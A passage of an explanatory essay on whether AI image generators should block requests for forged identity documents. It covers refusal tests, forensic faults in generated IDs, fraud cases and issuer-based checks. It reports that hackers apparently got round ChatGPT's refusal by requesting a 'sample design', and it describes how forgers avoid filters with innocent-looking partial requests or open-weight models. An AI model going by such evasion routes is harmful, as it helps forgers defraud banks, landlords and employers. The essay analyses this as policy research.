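| OpenAI | September 2026 | Images 2.5, probably 245 prompts on wrongdoing | A picture that breaks OpenAI's policy | Sells the generator |
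| Zhu and colleagues | October 2026 | 11 models, 669 requests each | Any result except a safety refusal | Propose a detection method of their own |

### What the tests leave out

An ordinary user's chance of getting a fake licence could be higher or lower than any of these figures. Testers copy requests that already work for other people, which raises their success rate. But they also tend to stop after a few attempts, while a forger with money at stake may keep trying for hours. A short test does not show whether the company would eventually close the forger's account. Journalists are also more likely to write about a chatbot that produces a fake passport than about one that refuses.

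Nobody seems to have measured false alarms on identity documents specifically. OpenAI published false-alarm rates for its 2025 generator, but its system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give none for the filters as a whole.

Some innocent requests look exactly like requests for forgeries. *IDSPACE* (2026) describes a program that makes artificial identity cards for testing identity checks. For comparison, the researchers had two OpenAI models replace the personal details on a sample card with fictional ones. Both complied, though one left the old expiry date in place and the other changed the background design. AI or Not would have counted each picture as a failure of the safeguards, but the researchers would have considered a refusal a false alarm.

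There is some evidence that better filters need not block many more innocent pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested several detection programs on 500 harmful images. The ready-made safety programs caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. GPT-5.4, a general language model, caught 62.6% when it applied only a general safety policy, and 90.8% when it checked each picture against specific conditions about what it could be used for. It wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures in either case. This supports the argument that companies could reasonably do more. But the harmless pictures were items such as guides, notices and app screens, whose makers had checked them for anything deceptive. Film props or specimen licences would have been much harder to classify.

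AI or Not and Dismislab also did not test whether the fakes would get past an identity check. A passport's machine-readable zone contains check digits calculated from its other characters, so a fake page can look right to a person but have the wrong check digits. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) concludes that generators imitate the look of a document but not its forensic details.

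### A fair test

A fair test would pair each forgery request with a similar request that the generator ought to accept. *UniSAFE* (2026), another academic benchmark, offers a starting point for telling the two apart. It forbids realistic fake passports and IDs, but permits clearly labelled examples that teach people about security features, and practice material for fraud detection with obviously fictional elements. A tester could then report both how often the generator produces forgeries and how often it refuses acceptable requests.

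A tester would report results separately for plain requests, edits of uploaded cards and disguised requests, in both the app and the developer interface. Cheap models need to be tested as carefully as expensive ones, because a forger can use whichever model refuses least. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists three image models from Google alone as of October.

Testers would also need to make many more attempts with each product than AI or Not did. To estimate a 5% miss rate to within two percentage points, a tester needs about 450 independent requests. If a generator refused 300 in a row, the tester could be fairly confident that its miss rate was below 1%, at least for requests of that kind. Graders who do not know which product made a picture should judge whether it is convincing. A cooperating bank or identity-checking company could also run the best fakes through its real system.

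Researchers can repeat a test as companies release new models. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran the same election-image tests on six generators in the spring and again in October. They found real safety improvements at only one company. Repeating identity-document tests in the same way would show whether OpenAI's refusals last from one version to the next.

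Such a test would be legally risky for an outsider to run, because OpenAI bans unsolicited testing and section 1028 is broad. A government body could run one with less legal risk than anyone else, but none seems to have published one.

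## What a filter cannot stop

If every company offering a public image generator installed a perfect filter, one that blocked all requests for forged documents and no innocent ones, some forgers would give up and others would make their fakes another way. If nearly all of them switched, a legal duty to filter would cost more than it saved, as in the earlier example with invented prices, and the police might as well concentrate on the users. The view that the company is the maker depends less on how many forgers would switch, because a print shop that forges licences cannot excuse itself by saying that the customer could have gone to another shop.

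Nobody seems to have measured how many forgers would switch to other methods if a filter blocked them. There is better evidence on which methods they could use instead and how well the resulting forgeries work.

### Other ways to make the picture

Several of the models in Vinogradov's study of generated documents are open-weight, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. In *IDSPACE*, researchers trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open-weight model, further on only 40 sample Albanian identity cards, using a server with two graphics cards, and no company was in a position to refuse. The resulting cards had the wrong layout and inconsistent lettering, so access to a model does not guarantee a good fake.

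The five models that produced high-fidelity documents in AI or Not's audit all appear to be closed-weight, meaning their makers have not released the model files. A forger who lost access to these models might have to accept a worse image until someone released an open-weight model of the same quality.

Forgers can also work without an image generator. Nazarenko made his templates by hand, and his competitors seem to have worked similarly. Vinogradov examined published samples from VerifTools and found a fixed set of templates on a limited number of backgrounds, with traces of ordinary image-editing software in the files' metadata. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026) still lists simple editing, and copying parts of one document into another, among the common forms of attack.

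Template-based fakes can be very good. *IDSPACE* is a program that fills in templates, and its researchers asked GPT-4o, a general AI model from 2024, to tell the program's cards from real ones. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o was right 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. With a few examples, it reached 59% at best.

Forgers can also combine generators with editing software. Das and colleagues describe how a large AI model can turn a picture of a card into a blank template, which a forger can then fill in with ordinary software. If a filter misses one such request, the template could be used to make thousands of fakes, but the filter's miss rate would include only the one request.

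A forger who already has a template can ask only for parts that look innocent. He might request a portrait of an invented woman with a neutral expression against a plain background. A filter that blocked this request would also block people who wanted a picture for a mock-up website or a training slide.

Some fraud involves no forged document. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by Socure, an identity-checking company, which suggests that offenders are exploiting genuine identities to get past traditional checks. An image generator's filter cannot stop someone who borrows or buys a real licence, because they don't need to generate a fake one.

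### Pictures that change their purpose

Even a filter that correctly judged what a user intended when he made an image could not tell how the image would be used later. *IDSPACE* provides 359,240 synthetic identity documents, of ten European types, for anyone to download. The researchers had a good reason to publish them, because two US government departments needed material for testing vendors' fraud-detection software and privacy rules make real documents scarce. For one official study of identity checks, the government had to recruit 3,991 people to photograph their own documents.

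The researchers left out working barcodes, so their cards should fail any check that scans one. But many checks don't scan barcodes, and a fraudster could download the same files that a software tester uses. A clear photograph of a film studio's prop passport could be misused in the same way if it ended up online. The generator was right to draw the prop, but no filter can control how other people later use it.

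### Marks that disappear or that nobody reads

OpenAI marks the provenance of its images with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. A screenshot normally loses the metadata because it creates a new file from what is on the screen. Many websites also discard metadata when they compress an upload. The watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, although heavy editing can damage it.

Das and colleagues warn that a forger can remove or alter such marks, that converting a file can strip them, and that the recipient's software may ignore them. A bank can reasonably treat a surviving mark as a reason to look more closely, but it learns very little from a missing one, partly because a fake made from a hand-drawn template never had a mark.

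### How generated documents fail

Vinogradov's January 2026 study is the most detailed forensic examination of what these models produce. It covered open-weight and commercial models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen, and Google's Nano Banana Pro. The test materials included some of Vinogradov's own identity documents and plastic cards. Vinogradov set four kinds of task, though not every model did all four, and inspected the results by eye.

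| Task | Typical faults |
|---|---|
| Draw a document from a description | Unreadable text, deformed fingers, a card with no signs of wear |
| Put a clean template on a table or in someone's hand | Wrong size or perspective, smoothed security patterns, deformed small letters |
| Replace the portrait | A face that looked like a digital photograph, not an engraving or an inkjet print; damage elsewhere on the card |
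| Add text in the style of the card | Wrong font, size or spacing; damage to words already there |

Physical processes such as laser engraving and printing with special inks leave tiny irregular textures on a real card. The faults arose because the models redrew these textures as smooth or evenly grainy patterns. The models also tended to alter parts of the card that Vinogradov had told them to leave alone. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk that a generated document would satisfy a forensic expert.

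The study is one specialist's judgement of selected examples and gives no success rates. Vinogradov did not submit any of the pictures to a working identity check, and he used the models without the extra training or retouching that a serious forger might add. The study also predates OpenAI's Images 2.0 and later models.

Besides the experiment with Albanian cards, *IDSPACE* reports another unfavourable result for generators, but it is much weaker evidence about current ones because the model tested dates from 2022, four years before the paper. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 designed for *inpainting*, or redrawing a selected part of a picture. They gave five fraud detectors pairs of documents, one from a research collection and one a generated copy with the same details, and counted how often each detector gave both the same verdict. The rate was about 50% for the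 Stable Diffusion copies and more than 90% for most versions of the researchers' own method.

The 50% is how often the detectors gave a generated copy the same verdict as its original, not the share of fakes they caught. About half the originals were fraudulent, so a detector that judged them all correctly would score about 50% whether it then called every copy genuine or every copy a fraud. The result shows that the copies were poor substitutes for the originals in testing software, but not whether they would get past a bank.

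A generator's accuracy also depends on the language. Das and colleagues report 200 attempts to have models write new text into identity cards. The characters were correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A bank in Dhaka may therefore spot a generated card more easily than a bank in Ohio, at least until the models improve.

### Fakes in use

Criminals have still used generated documents. The fake military card that Genians investigated was part of an attack it detected in July 2025. An email that appeared to come from a South Korean military institution asked the recipient to review draft identity cards for military employees. According to Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), the linked file was a disguised shortcut that downloaded a picture of a card and a malicious program when opened. The company believes the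 hackers got round ChatGPT's refusal by asking for something like a sample design.

The picture's metadata showed that it came from ChatGPT. This helped the investigators afterwards, but somebody who thinks he is checking a colleague's draft has no reason to inspect the metadata. The card also only had to look plausible for a few moments while the program started, and never had to pass an identity check. Lee (2025) writes in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that the campaign's targets included journalists and human rights activists, and that it was unclear how many victims the hackers had breached.

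Das and colleagues also cite 2024 alerts from the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, confirming that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate driving licences and other documents for bank and loan fraud. Their survey's summary of the alerts does not establish how much of this involved public tools.

Lenders gave stronger warnings in 2026, mostly about proof of income. Richard Atkinson, who heads Experian's fraud and identity work in Australia and New Zealand, said that spotting AI-made payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible", and that the fakes had improved markedly when Nano Banana Pro came out in November 2025 (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*). In the United States, the attorney Peter Idziak warned that a convincing fake bank statement now takes seconds to make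 (Sexton, 2026, *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*).

Experian sells fraud-prevention services, so it benefits when lenders worry. These warnings are also weaker evidence about licences than they might seem. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) too is about bank statements and payslips. These documents have no hologram or engraved portrait to imitate, and a lender may never have seen a genuine payslip from the borrower's employer.

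### Strict checks and lax ones

Vinogradov found that Nano Banana Pro degraded a card's security features, while Atkinson blames it for fakes that reviewers cannot spot. Both can be right because they are describing different examinations. Vinogradov examined fine detail with a specialist's knowledge of how printers make cards, whereas a loan officer sees a compressed picture on a screen, perhaps for less than a minute.

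Vinogradov acknowledges this difference. Low resolution, blur and poor lighting hide the textures that reveal a fake, and a forger can add all three on purpose. Some verification services also seem to judge a document mainly by its general appearance. A service could refuse blurred photographs, but it would turn away honest customers with old phones.

People who handle identity documents at work can be lax too. Richard Jaensch did not need an image generator to pass off a false identity document that described him as a diplomat. Judge Wynn wrote in an opinion on the appeal, *United States v. Jaensch* (2011), that Jaensch had used it successfully for several years with court staff, among others.

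Software does not reliably make up for human inattention. Das and colleagues copied the layouts of real documents, used generative editing to change the names and faces, and printed 140 fake cards on plastic. They then tested nine detectors on 560 photographs of the fakes and 136 of genuine documents. At their default settings, the detectors accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. Making them stricter was impractical, because at a setting that would accept only 1% of the fakes, even the detector that did best at that setting would have rejected 73% of the genuine documents.

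The detectors were research programs and general AI models such as GPT-5, not the commercial products that banks buy, and they had not seen these card designs in training. Commercial systems also miss forgeries. In another study that the survey covers, a new method found 276 frauds among 20,448 Canadian identity documents, and the existing detectors had missed 222 of them.

A fraudster can also improve his chances by trying several services. If ten exchanges each had an independent 20% chance of accepting his fake, he would have about an 89% chance of getting an account at at least one, even though a forensic expert could reject the same picture every time.

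### A bad fake can still be a crime

The main offences in section 1028 do not depend on whether a fake would survive a forensic examination. The penalty clause, in the text on govinfo, covers a document that "is or appears to be" a federal identification document. The test is how the document appears, presumably to an ordinary person, so the clause can cover a card that a specialist could recognise at once as false.

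The document need not imitate a real agency's work. *United States v. Fuller* (2008) upheld a man's conviction for possessing a false document and held that prosecutors did not have to prove it appeared to come from an agency that exists. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions cite the decision as approving the words "was or appeared to be". The case concerned a different offence in the same section, but the wording is close enough that a court would probably treat a generated card with an invented federal seal the same way.

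The law also covers some people whose requests no American company could refuse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Identification Document*, an archived page for prosecutors, explains that American jurisdiction over offences involving US identification documents extends abroad. Someone running an open-weight model in another country could therefore break section 1028 by making a fake US passport, though the authorities would still have to find and extradite them.

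Many of the low-fidelity cards in AI or Not's audit may be good enough to count as false documents but too poor to open an account. Garbled fine print would not be a defense for an AI company accused of knowingly producing one, unless the card was so bad that nobody would take it for official. Quality would matter more in a negligence case, because a fake that fools nobody causes little loss.

### Checks that do not depend on the picture

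The best defences on the receiving side check signed data instead of judging a photograph. A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and portrait, which the issuing country signs digitally with a secret key. A chip reader uses the matching public key to verify that the data came from that country and that nobody has changed them. Without the secret key, an image generator cannot produce the signature, even though it can draw the page.

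Das and colleagues point out that reading the chip has limits. It requires suitable equipment and does not fit many remote checks. A criminal can also relay signals from a genuine chip elsewhere, so the check must still establish that the customer is the person in the stored portrait. Ordinary American driving licences have no such chip.

Vinogradov summarises several other precautions that Singapore's central bank recommends. One is to ask for a short video of the customer tilting the document, because a real hologram changes with the angle, unlike a flat imitation. Another is to check the details against trusted data sources. The best source is the issuer, because even a convincing picture fails the check if the licensing agency has no record of a licence with that number, name and date of birth.

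The table gives the likely results for a forger who has a convincing picture of a document but no physical card.

| Check | Fake with invented details | Fake with a real person's details | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks at the photograph | May pass | May pass | Few people know what to look for |
| Software looks for signs of forgery | May pass | May pass | Detectors miss fakes and reject genuine documents |
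| Video of the document being tilted | Probably fails | Probably fails | A forger may make a better physical copy or a fake video |
| Issuer's records | Fails | May pass unless the issuer also compares the portrait | The recipient needs access to the records |
| Passport chip | Fails | Fails | Many documents have no chip |

These checks work whichever software the forger used, so an AI company could argue that they make its own filter unnecessary. If banks read chips and checked documents with their issuers, they would also stop fakes made with Photoshop and open-weight models, which a filter on ChatGPT cannot stop.

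The argument is a good reason to improve the checks, but it does not excuse the tool. Banks receive fake documents, but so do landlords and small employers, who usually cannot query a licensing agency. The target of the military email had no reason to think he was checking anybody's identity. Stricter checks also make things harder for honest customers, some of whom have no passport or no phone that can read one. And producing a fake is still an offence if a bank rejects it.

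A filter and a good check also reinforce each other. Suppose 200 people each want a fake ID to try once at a bank. If a perfect filter blocked them, 160 would find an equally good fake elsewhere.

| | Bank accepts 30% of fakes | Bank accepts 15% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 frauds | 30 frauds |
| Perfect filter on public tools | 48 frauds | 24 frauds |

On these invented figures, halving the bank's errors prevents more frauds than perfecting the filter. But the filter prevents a fifth of the frauds whether or not the bank halves its errors, and doing both prevents more than doing either alone.

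The company's argument would become stronger as checks improved, because the filter prevents twelve frauds when the bank is careless and only six when it is more careful. If almost everyone who relied on identity documents could verify them with the issuer, a forged picture would cause so little loss that leaving out the filter might no longer be negligent. But most people who receive a photograph of a driving licence today have no way to check it except by looking at it.
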